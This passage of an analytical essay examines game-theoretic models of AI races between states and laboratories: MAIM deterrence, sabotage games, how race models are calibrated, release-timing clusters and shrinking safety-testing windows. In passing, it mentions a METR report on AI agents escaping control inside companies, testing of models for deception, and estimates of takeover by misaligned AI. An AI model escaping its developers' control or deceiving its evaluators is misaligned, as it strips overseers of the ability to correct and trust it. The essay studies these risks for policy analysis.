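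Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that vague red lines can deter rivals. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test where that threshold lies.

"No human help" is a fairly good focal point, for the same reason that "no gas" was. But a laboratory could stay within that limit by keeping a few researchers nominally in charge. By 2026, Amodei was warning that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that change had no obvious starting date.

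Even a clear line is useless if rivals can't see who has crossed it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines the United States mistaking a Chinese stockpile of chips for a dash to superintelligence when China is only expanding its cloud computing. Rivals could also miss a real dash, because an advance in algorithms may leave little for satellites to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals.

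False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival makes a real bid in one year out of twenty, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90 percent of those years and 10 percent of the others. About two thirds of the alarms would then be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections. MIRI considers the second argument circular, because a state would need those inspections to detect violations, and it can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect.

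A state may also not know who sabotaged its project. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, since the risk of sabotage deters even if the saboteur stays anonymous. However, they also suggest that early, limited sabotage could warn a rival that it had crossed a line. A rival that thinks the damage was an accident, or blames the wrong country, will not get the warning.

### Would sabotage be enough to deter?

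Sabotage could start a war, so a state might not dare to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States reserved the option of responding to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Sabotage might also only delay a project. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises the more basic objection that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well try.

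A little algebra makes the objection precise. Let *V* be the value of success, *s* the probability that sabotage stops the project, and *L* any loss from sabotage beyond the project itself. Compared with stopping voluntarily, a bid is worthwhile if

(1 − *s*)*V* > *sL*

If *L* is zero, a state will make the bid unless sabotage is certain to succeed. With *V* at 100 and *s* at 90 percent, *L* must be more than 11 to deter it. If *s* is only 50 percent, *L* must be more than 100. Unreliable sabotage therefore deters only if it comes with a large further punishment, such as a serious risk of war. MIRI fears that MAIM would end up relying on this.

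Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that continues development despite threats. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less provocative methods. But *Against racing to AGI*, which prefers deterrence to racing, warns that if protection made projects immune to hacking and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat.

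### Four opposing essays

RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked several experts how an AGI race would affect international security. The experts' essays, collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), contain almost no mathematics.

Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were very uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Fast and visible progress would give states more accurate expectations, and AGI itself could help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate.

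Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed is the problem. Companies that once held models back for many months now often give outside testers only days or weeks to examine them. In a crisis, automated weapons could start a "flash war" before leaders understood what was happening. The Cold War powers had years to develop deterrence and ways of talking to each other, but the balance of power in AI could change within weeks.

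Their disagreement depends largely on transparency. Kreps assumed that governments could see roughly how capable their rivals' systems were, but admitted that a state might gain by hiding its progress while others revealed theirs. If racing makes states more secretive, Kreps's own argument becomes a reason to slow down. They also expected very different timelines. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people.

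In his essay, Fearon doubts the first step of the argument for MAIM, that AGI could disable a well-prepared nuclear force. An attacker would need thousands of things to go right at once, with no chance of a realistic test, and a frightened state could add decoys or smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, a major conflict was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side tended to win. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of escalation, so the side that cares more may win. Schelling's example of the rocking boat works the same way if both passengers rock it. If Fearon is right, it isn't worth racing desperately for superintelligence or going to war to stop a rival from doing so.

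Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe. An attack on a rival's AI project could look attractive to a government that wrongly expected the rival to become invincible. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise warns that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

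He also points out that a state can try to prevent an attack by protecting its AI projects so that attacks fail, or by leaving them vulnerable to reassure its rival, but it can't do both fully. MAIM leans toward vulnerability. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) prefer to make the American AI industry more resilient.

### Root's sabotage game

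In Root's 2026 RAND paper, the United States and China sabotage each other rather than only threatening to. They first play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation would bring the fastest growth but both choose sabotage.

An invented example shows what such a result requires. Two countries' economies each grow by 10 if neither sabotages the other. Sabotage reduces the saboteur's growth by 1 and the victim's by 6. A country's payoff is its own growth plus *w* times its lead over the other, which is negative if it is behind. The table gives one country's payoff when *w* is 0.5.

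| | Rival holds back | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 1.5 |
| Sabotage | 11.5 | 3 |

Sabotage adds 5*w* − 1 to a country's payoff whatever the rival does, so the country gains from it when *w* is above 0.2. A country that cared only about its own growth would never do it.

MAIM also tacitly assumes that a state will be left alone if it holds back. Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person expects to be safe standing still. If *w* is always 0.5, the rival sabotages the state even when it holds back, so the state has no reason to do so. MAIM needs *w* to be below 0.2 during ordinary AI development and above 0.2 when someone makes a bid for superintelligence. The debate over MAIM has mostly been about whether states would dare to attack, and much less about whether they would refrain when nobody was making a bid.

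In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret while both kept developing AI at a slower pace. This outcome looks more like Root's equilibrium than MAIM, though MIRI cautions that the sample is limited.

Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition made restraint easier in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues. But repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it, since constant sabotage is still an equilibrium, and a wonder weapon might end the game before the victim could respond. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after including accumulating dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

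### What the algebra adds and leaves out

Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström modeled Schelling's 1958 question formally in "Arms Races and Negotiations" (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2004). Nearly all their players prefer mutual restraint, but a few would arm whatever the other did, and under some conditions everyone arms because each player is unsure of the other's preferences.

A version about sabotage shows how. Suppose an attack costs a state between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and only that state knows its cost. An attack is worth 1 against a rival that holds back and 10 against a rival that attacks. The 10 percent of states with a cost below 1 attack whatever their rival does. Because of them, an attack is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 on average, so 19 percent of states now want to attack. That raises the value of attacking again, and the share rises to 27 percent,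 then 34, and eventually 100.

The share that attacks stops at 50 percent if attacking an attacking rival is worth 9, and at 33 percent if it is worth 8. Arnold describes the same spiral in words, with each side attacking because it expects the other to, but a verbal account can't show whether the spiral stops. Baliga and Sjöström also found that talks beforehand can make an arms race very unlikely if committed aggressors are rare enough.

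Informal retellings can also omit a model's conditions. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the idea of a "suicide region" to argue that states will race even if a catastrophe is likely. In the formal version, a high enough risk would stop the race, because deploying AGI would no longer be worthwhile.

Payoffs alone cannot explain why Schelling's respondents chose to meet at Grand Central. In a payoff table that lists every possible meeting place, meeting at any of them is an equilibrium, and all the equilibria are equally good. Schelling thought one could no more deduce a focal point from the payoffs than prove formally that a joke was funny.

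Conventions matter in the same way for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training an AI as normal and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous. A table with a single option called "sabotage" does not distinguish a missile strike from a computer virus. A modeller can add options, and can include uncertainty as Baliga and Sjöström did, but has to list the possibilities in advance. Schelling ran crisis games partly because players come up with moves that no analyst would have listed.

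### Walt's complaint

The political scientist Stephen Walt started a dispute about formal methods with "Rigor or Rigor Mortis?" (*International Security*, 1999). He judged theories by their logical consistency, originality and fit with evidence. He argued that formal work on security was consistent, but often restated familiar ideas in mathematics and seldom tested them carefully. He also worried that political scientists who valued technique too highly would push out other kinds of research.

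Several formal theorists replied in the same journal later that year. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and James Morrow argued that consistency has to come first, because evidence can't properly test a theory whose assumptions contradict each other. Frank Zagare added that the informal theory of nuclear deterrence was inconsistent. Robert Powell described modelling as a process in which researchers keep revising a model as they learn from its results and the evidence what is missing.

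The debate over MAIM is a good example of how formal models can help. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation, and critics and defenders spent months arguing about how closely it resembled nuclear deterrence. Even a two-by-two game makes it obvious that MAIM requires states to leave a restrained rival alone.

Walt's point about originality also has some force. Root's starting result is the prisoner's dilemma, which was already 76 years old. Fearon is a leading formal theorist, but he made his case about AGI without equations. They would probably have added little, because his argument depends on facts about submarines, decoys and smuggling.

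MIRI asked in 2025 why states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from restricting exports. MAIM would predict this lack of threats and sabotage if nobody had yet made a bid for superintelligence. It fits Root's basic game less well, because both sides in that game sabotage from the start, unless export controls count as sabotage or other sabotage was happening in secret.

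## Can the parameters be measured?

Secret sabotage would make it hard to tell Root's game from MAIM, and most quantities in race models are also at least partly hidden. Outsiders can roughly count the rivals, compare their capabilities and, with some help from the companies, learn how they divide their computing power. There is only indirect evidence of how much time a developer saves by cutting safety or how much it gains by being first. Nobody has observed the hazard of a disaster, the enmity between rivals or the capability spread in the 2013 model.

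### Rivals, leads and computing power

Even the number of rivals depends on who counts them. Gan's model has three laboratories, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, counted five to ten firms building frontier AI in the United States alone. It was proposing rules for these firms, so it had reason to include any that could build a dangerous system, whether or not they could win a race. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two laboratories to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

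The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms. A government deciding whether to pause needs the second figure, which can't be observed until the United States pauses.

AI companies know how they divide their computing power, and the AI Futures Project reports that many have begun sharing this kind of information with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. An auditor would still have to decide what counts as safety research, which the AI Futures Project expects to be very difficult because most research will probably improve both safety and capability. There is no good public figure for the split, and Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend 50 percent on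 capability research and 5 percent on safety. An error in these shares affects the result less than an error in the number of rivals. When Gan assumes 25 percent for capability research and refits the model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 66 percent.

### Time saved and prizes won

Modellers usually choose the size of the safety-speed trade-off themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the rules made unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Roussel and colleagues allow a state only two levels of safety, complete safety or a 15 percent risk.

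The shrinking time for outside testing that Brundage described may be the best real-world clue. It suggests that a company can release a model months earlier by testing less. But the company can train its next model while testers examine the last one, so the effect of less testing on its progress toward AGI could be much smaller.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that safer development doesn't have to be slower, because some policies would reduce risk without much effect on innovation. They recommend building up the government's ability to regulate before it imposes many rules. They may be right about governments, but a laboratory that delays a training run to investigate a warning sign still loses time. Abraham and colleagues suggest that hurried development might instead slow everyone down, by causing small accidents that lead to a public backlash.

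The value of being first is easy to overstate. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but the incentive to race depends on the difference between winning and losing. In the earlier example of their game, the winner got 10, the loser got 2, and accelerating was worth 1.6 before counting the danger. If the winner got 6.5 and the loser got 5.5, the total would still be 12, but accelerating would be worth only 0.2. The second country might even do better than the first by learning from the first's mistakes.

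### Hazard, enmity and capability spread

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about the size of the hazard. Suppose frontier development had gone 48 months without one. A constant hazard of 6 percent a month would produce such a run about one time in twenty, so it would still be barely compatible with the record. Over an 18-month race, the same hazard would mean a two-in-three chance of catastrophe. Past models were also less capable, so the hazard may have been lower then.

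The AI Futures Project compares its example of a 1 percent monthly risk limit with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Engineers can use tests of individual parts and a long record of flights to show that an aircraft meets that limit. Estimates of AI risk rest only on judgment, and they answer different questions. Gan takes a figure of 75 percent for the risk in a full-speed race from the AI Futures Project, and notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives the same figure for a race with almost no safety effort. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan reasonably argues that an estimate for a full-speed race should be higher than an estimate that averages over every way AI might develop.

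Enmity has a fairly concrete meaning in the 2013 model, though nobody has measured it. Given the model's payoffs, it is the highest risk of disaster that a team would accept to win, if the alternative were a completely safe victory by its rival. Researchers could ask officials or executives how much risk they would accept, but they might not answer honestly.

AI companies' public statements are a poor substitute for direct measurement. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and argues that companies talk this way partly to avoid regulation. Such a statement may show only what a company thinks will persuade officials.

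The capability spread looks easier to observe, but the model expresses it in units of the advantage that a team gains by giving up all safety. Converting a lead in months into this unit requires knowing how many months giving up all safety would save. For the American lead of 4 to 8 months, with enmity at 1 and capabilities public, the 2013 formulas give a risk of disaster between 0 and 33 percent if giving up all safety saves 6 months, and between 33 and 67 percent if it saves 12.

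### Where Gan's numbers come from

Calibration means setting parameters by assumption or to match chosen targets, rather than estimating them statistically from data. Gan's paper is unusually open about its calibration, and the table lists the main inputs.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a full-speed race | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75 percent | AI Futures Project |
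| Probability with a legal limit on each company's risk | 40 percent | AI Futures Project |
| Number of laboratories | 3 | AI Futures Project |
| Computing power spent on capability research | 50 percent | Assumption |
| Prize as a share of everything the laboratories have at stake | 50 percent | Assumption |
| Productivity of safety research | 0.086 a month | Chosen to give the 40 percent |
| Strength of the contest | 0.075 a month | Chosen to give the 50 percent research share |

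The AI Futures Project offered its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was "highly uncertain" about how fast AI would advance and how hard it would be to make AI safe. Gan also treats the project's 40 percent figure as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the race, although the original proposal was a limit on risk.

The last row matters most for the claim that competition for the prize drives the race. At a 50 percent research share, a month's delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083. If speed did not affect who won the prize, a laboratory would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0075, so it would slow down. Gan therefore sets the strength of the contest to account for the remaining 0.075. The model cannot show that the contest is strong, because its strength is set to account for whatever the other forces do not explain about the 50 percent share. If laboratories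 race because their investors are impatient or their managers are overconfident, this method attributes that to the contest as well.

The fit also cannot separate the contest's two components, the size of the prize and how much a head start helps to win it, because a laboratory's incentive depends on their product. The same 50 percent share results if the prize is half the total stakes and a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, if the prize is a quarter of the stakes and the multiplier is 6, or if the prize is three quarters and the multiplier is 1.8.

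Lowering the probability of catastrophe at full speed weakens the case for a strong contest:

| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | Hazard avoided by one month's delay | Reduction needed to accept the delay, without a contest |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 0.083 | 0.0075 |
| 25 percent | 0.017 | 0.0075 |
| 10 percent | 0.0063 | 0.0075 |
| 5 percent | 0.0031 | 0.0075 |

At 25 percent, a common rule would lower the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. On average, more than half of that reduction would come from making each laboratory take into account the danger to the others. Below about 12 percent, laboratories would put more than half of their computing power into capability research even if there were no prize for speed.

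The researchers' survey medians fall in that range. So a 50 percent share could mean that laboratories face a severe danger and a fierce contest, or that the danger is about 12 percent and there is no contest. Their behaviour also depends on how much danger they believe in. A laboratory that doubts the risk may hurry without thinking much about its rivals.

The result also depends on the length of the race. If the race is shorter than about 13 months, 50 percent is not an equilibrium at any strength of contest. Gan reports that the medians in the AI Futures Project's own published forecasts run from 9 to 18 months, a range that includes this threshold.

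### What would distinguish a dilemma from a coordination game?

In the RAND game by Abraham and colleagues, both countries may accelerate whether the danger, *c*, is smaller than the benefit of accelerating, *G* (a prisoner's dilemma), or larger (a coordination game). Better data on racing therefore would not identify which game they are playing.

Knowing what each country expected would help. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* accelerates if *c* is less than *G*/*q*. If it accelerates when *q* is 50 percent, *c* must be less than 2*G*, and if it accelerates when *q* is 90 percent, *c* must be less than 1.11*G*. Both limits still allow either game. Acceleration would prove that a country was in a prisoner's dilemma only if the country was certain its rival would hold back.

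Restraint is more informative. A country that holds back must have a *c* above *G*/*q*, and therefore above *G*, so it cannot be in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated game, however, it might hold back only because it fears that its rival would retaliate. The cleanest evidence would come from a country that was confident of its rival's restraint, could have accelerated without the rival noticing, and still held back. The public would probably not hear of such a decision, though an archive might preserve a record of it, as one preserved the British memorandum on the Seistan railway.

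Inspections could create better evidence by raising *q* at a known date. If one country let inspectors confirm that it had slowed down and the other sped up anyway, that would be a strong sign of a dilemma. An accidental slowdown is harder to interpret because its cause, such as a chip shortage, also changes the other country's chances of winning and therefore *G*.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the benefits and risks the same way. If they don't, one government could face the payoffs of a dilemma while the other would gladly hold back if the first did, and evidence about the first would be little help in estimating the second's payoffs.

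### Drug research and disk drives

Economists have studied real technology races with much better data. In "Racing to Invest?" (*Journal of Economics & Management Strategy*, 1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson used the internal records of ten large drug companies, broken down by research programme, to check whether a company spent more on a particular kind of drug when its rivals did. They found little sign of racing once they allowed for scientific advances that affected every company. A company's own research tended to succeed more when its rivals' research did, which suggests that knowledge spread between companies.

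A similar study of AI would need spending by project, because company totals could rise together even if no laboratory was reacting to another. A better chip or a published algorithm, for example, might lead every laboratory to speed up in the same month, just as a regional crisis can raise several countries' military budgets.

Josh Lerner studied makers of disk drives between 1971 and 1988 in "An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race" (*RAND Journal of Economics*, 1997). He measured every firm's progress by the amount of data that fit on a given area of disk. Firms behind the leader were more likely to bring out a better drive. This fits models in which laggards try harder, but catching up may also be easier than breaking new ground. The same ambiguity exists in AI. Laggards can train on the output of the leader's models, so a laggard that gains on the leader hasn't necessarily cut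 safety to do so.

Mitsuru Igami went further in "Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma" (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2017), which examines the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how much a firm would earn from the new drives, depending on how many rivals sold them. Igami then inferred the innovation costs that would make the firms' actual timing their best choice, and could remove one motive at a time, as Gan does. Established firms had strong reasons to move before new entrants and lower costs of doing so, but they were reluctant to take sales from their own older drives. That reluctance explained at least 57 percent of the gap in innovation between them and the entrants.

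Like Gan, Igami inferred a hidden quantity from behaviour by assuming that firms choose well, but Igami had many decisions to explain. Suppose, as an invented example, that firms' costs of upgrading are spread evenly between 0 and some unknown maximum. If a quarter of them upgrade in a year when the new product would earn 30, the maximum must be 120. The model then predicts that half will upgrade when the product would earn 60, which data from another year could contradict. With only the first year's data, the model could be made to fit any result. Gan has only the equivalent of that first year, and its figure is an assumption.

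Igami and Kosuke Uetake later studied how the disk drive industry shrank from about a dozen firms to three. They found that more competition increased innovation up to a point, after which the effect levelled off. A comparable estimate for AI would be relevant to the disagreement over whether adding developers speeds up a race.

The commercial parts of this work are the most likely to transfer to AI. Economists could use prices, sales and customers' switching between models to estimate how much a few months' lead is worth commercially. The disk drive data contain nothing like a shared hazard, though, because no firm's new product could have destroyed the whole industry and its customers. Applied to AI laboratories, Igami's method could at best estimate the combined effect of how much danger they believe there is and how much they care about it, without separating the two. There are also only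 a few frontier laboratories, their history is short, and AI is changing the speed of their research while economists collect the data.

### Asking experts and language models

Where there is nothing to count, researchers can ask people for estimates. METR (2026) showed how little this can yield, in its review of a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of its models, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, and the wording and framing of the questions caused problems. Earlier research by METR had also found that people's answers to such surveys are often poorly calibrated. (In well-calibrated answers, things that people call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.)

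If a company's own staff struggle to judge how much AI is speeding up their work, outsiders' estimates of the risk of catastrophe in a future race deserve even less confidence. These estimates are still worth collecting because they show which inputs people disagree about.

Language models can take the place of the experts. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory's decision about when to release an AI that helps both hackers and defenders. Its success rates for five tasks, such as finding a flaw or testing a patch, came from a panel of language models using a version of the Delphi method. In the original, experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The paper found that giving defenders early access was best across the whole range of uncertainty that the panel produced.

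That range leaves out errors that all the models share. If ten judges are each typically off by 20 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by about 6. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by about 18, even though the judges may seem to agree closely. Language models trained on much of the same text could easily have errors this correlated. The method suits success rates for software tasks better than enmity or the probability of a catastrophe, because researchers can at least test the success rates afterward.

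### Testing the case for deregulation

Without estimating a model, Abiri tests the assumptions behind a policy of racing, which means dropping safety rules to stay ahead. Abiri argues that this policy makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows innovation substantially, and racing without safeguards improves national security. Abiri rejects all three assumptions.

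The evidence against lasting leads comes from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which reports that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. But a gap in test scores depends on the test. Two models that both approach the maximum score will look similar even if one is much better at harder work. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 4 to 8 months also suggests that a real lead remained in 2026. And a short lead does not make a race safe. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, close races are the most dangerous.

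The evidence on regulation is less relevant. Abiri cites a study in which financial technology firms raised 15 percent more funding after they entered a "regulatory sandbox", where firms try out products under a regulator's supervision, often with some of the usual rules relaxed. The result suggests that contact with a regulator can reassure investors, but it does not measure how many months a frontier laboratory would lose to thorough safety tests.

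The third assumption is the hardest to test because it combines the hazard with the value of being first. Abiri argues that deregulation makes disinformation, biological weapons and eventually uncontrollable AI more likely. A supporter of racing could accept this and still believe a rival's victory would be worse.

### Evidence that companies withhold

The companies hold some of the best evidence, and competition gives them a reason not to share it. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from AI's contribution to research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the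 range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

Modellers could use this figure, since a six-month lead at twice the old pace represents as much progress as a one-year lead did before. Across the estimate's full range, six months would equal anywhere from 8 to 18 months at the old pace. But outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying that it could accelerate other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

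Companies had withheld less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. But that report was about AI agents escaping control inside the companies, so the difference may be due more to the subject than to companies becoming more secretive.

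A House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted November report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. But a company that wanted to slow the race would also have reason to keep this information from rivals, so we cannot tell from the refusal which motive is stronger.

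## Do AI developers react to each other's releases?

AI companies can withhold internal data, but model release dates are public, so they are the obvious place to test the action-reaction hypothesis in AI. If the hypothesis is right, a rival's release should lead a developer to bring its own release forward, shorten its safety testing or spend more on research. Restraint by one developer should also lead others to slow down.

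Nobody appears to have published a statistical test of these predictions. Researchers have built several datasets of releases, but for other purposes. The largest comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI found that 11 percent of releases reached the EU later than the US or not at all, compared with 7 percent in the UK. It attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. Because GovAI measures delays relative to the US launch, its measure would not detect a model that a company rushed out everywhere to answer a rival.

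The dataset is still useful for showing how easily releases can fall close together by coincidence. The four companies released something every eight days on average. If each had made a quarter of the releases, at random times, any launch would have had a 49 percent chance of being followed within a week by a release from one of the other three. The chance is probably higher now, because companies release models more often than they did in 2018.

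Economists have compiled smaller lists of release dates to study how investors react. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) lists 47 major releases. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, found that the shares most sensitive to growth in AI use beat the least sensitive by 1.7 percent in the five days around a leading developer's release. Investors evidently care about these releases, but their reactions don't show how other developers respond.

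### A model of release dates

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms whose AI gets better and safer the longer they work on it. The first to release takes a larger share of the market, 70 percent in the main example. A firm with no rival would release at time 2.40, and the best time for society is 2.64. A firm with a rival releases at 0.38 because it fears coming second.

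Qi's conclusion that both firms release at 0.38, and that real releases should therefore come in clusters, doesn't follow from the model's payoffs. If both release at 0.38, each earns about 0.15, but a firm that lets its rival go first and waits until 2.40 earns about 0.21, because its much better product makes up for getting only 30 percent of the market. So one firm should release early and the other much later.

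In Qi's model, a firm hurries because its rival might release first. Once the rival releases, the firm can't be first and has no more reason to hurry. As with the two patent-seeking firms, a test that looked only at what happened after each move could fail to detect the race.

### Two clusters of releases

As evidence of clustering, Qi points to November 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on the 12th, xAI released Grok 4.1 on the 17th, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. If four developers each launched a major model every 13 weeks, on unrelated dates, the chance that all four launches in a cycle would fall within the same two weeks would be about 1.5 percent. The chance of this happening at least once in three years would be about 16 percent. Coincidence is therefore a plausible explanation, though not the most likely one. A shared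 wish to launch before the end of the year would make such a cluster more likely.

At least one of these launches, that of Opus 4.5, was not a response to the one before it, Gemini 3. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute began testing Opus 4.5 on 13 November, five days before Gemini 3 came out. Anthropic might have heard that Gemini 3 was coming, but it was already preparing its own launch.

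The evidence of a reaction is stronger in OpenAI's case. In early December, Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT and delayed other products, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Delays Products Amid Competitive Pressure*, which cites a Financial Times report on an internal memo. Qi attributes the memo to Gemini 3's lead on major benchmarks. OpenAI then released GPT-5.2. The memo shows that a rival's success changed how OpenAI used its resources, but it doesn't show that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 less as a result.

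The second cluster began on 16 July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Within days Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of a widely used ranking, and Google released new models too. Anthropic can't have trained Opus 5 in a few days, so K3 could at most have affected when Opus 5 came out. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, mentions speculation that American companies keep finished models in reserve to release in response to a competitor. He finds the sequence consistent with this but cautions that no public evidence confirms it. K3 had entered the ranking in third place, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Anthropic may not have needed to respond to it.

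Spending is even harder to interpret, because developers would have needed more AI chips to serve their customers even if they had ignored each other. Demand for chips kept growing after DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model in January 2025. Quarterly revenue at Nvidia, the main supplier, rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. People were also using far more AI. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, weekly use rose about a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026.

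### Time for outside testing

Some companies let outside organisations test a model before release. The table gives the testing periods that miclchen found in public documents. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong.

| Model | Released | Time for outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruitment of testers began about 7 months before release |
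| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 working days for the UK institute, a week for its US counterpart |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Too little time can make a test worthless. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

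Testing time clearly fell, mostly in 2024, with no steady trend since. The entries aren't fully comparable, because different organisations run different tests and OpenAI did not disclose how long GPT-4's testers had access. Many companies give no figures.

Competition is a plausible cause of the fall, but there are others. In 2025, when reporters asked about shorter safety reviews, OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, credited automation with helping the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. Companies also release more models now, and a small upgrade may need less testing than a completely new system. Showing that rivals caused the fall would require evidence that testing was shorter just after a rival's launch, and nine models are too few to establish that.

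### Reactions written down in advance

Several companies' safety policies set out how they might respond to a less careful rival. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the 13 policies that developers had published by October 2025. At least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to a model's risk compared with that of competitors' models.

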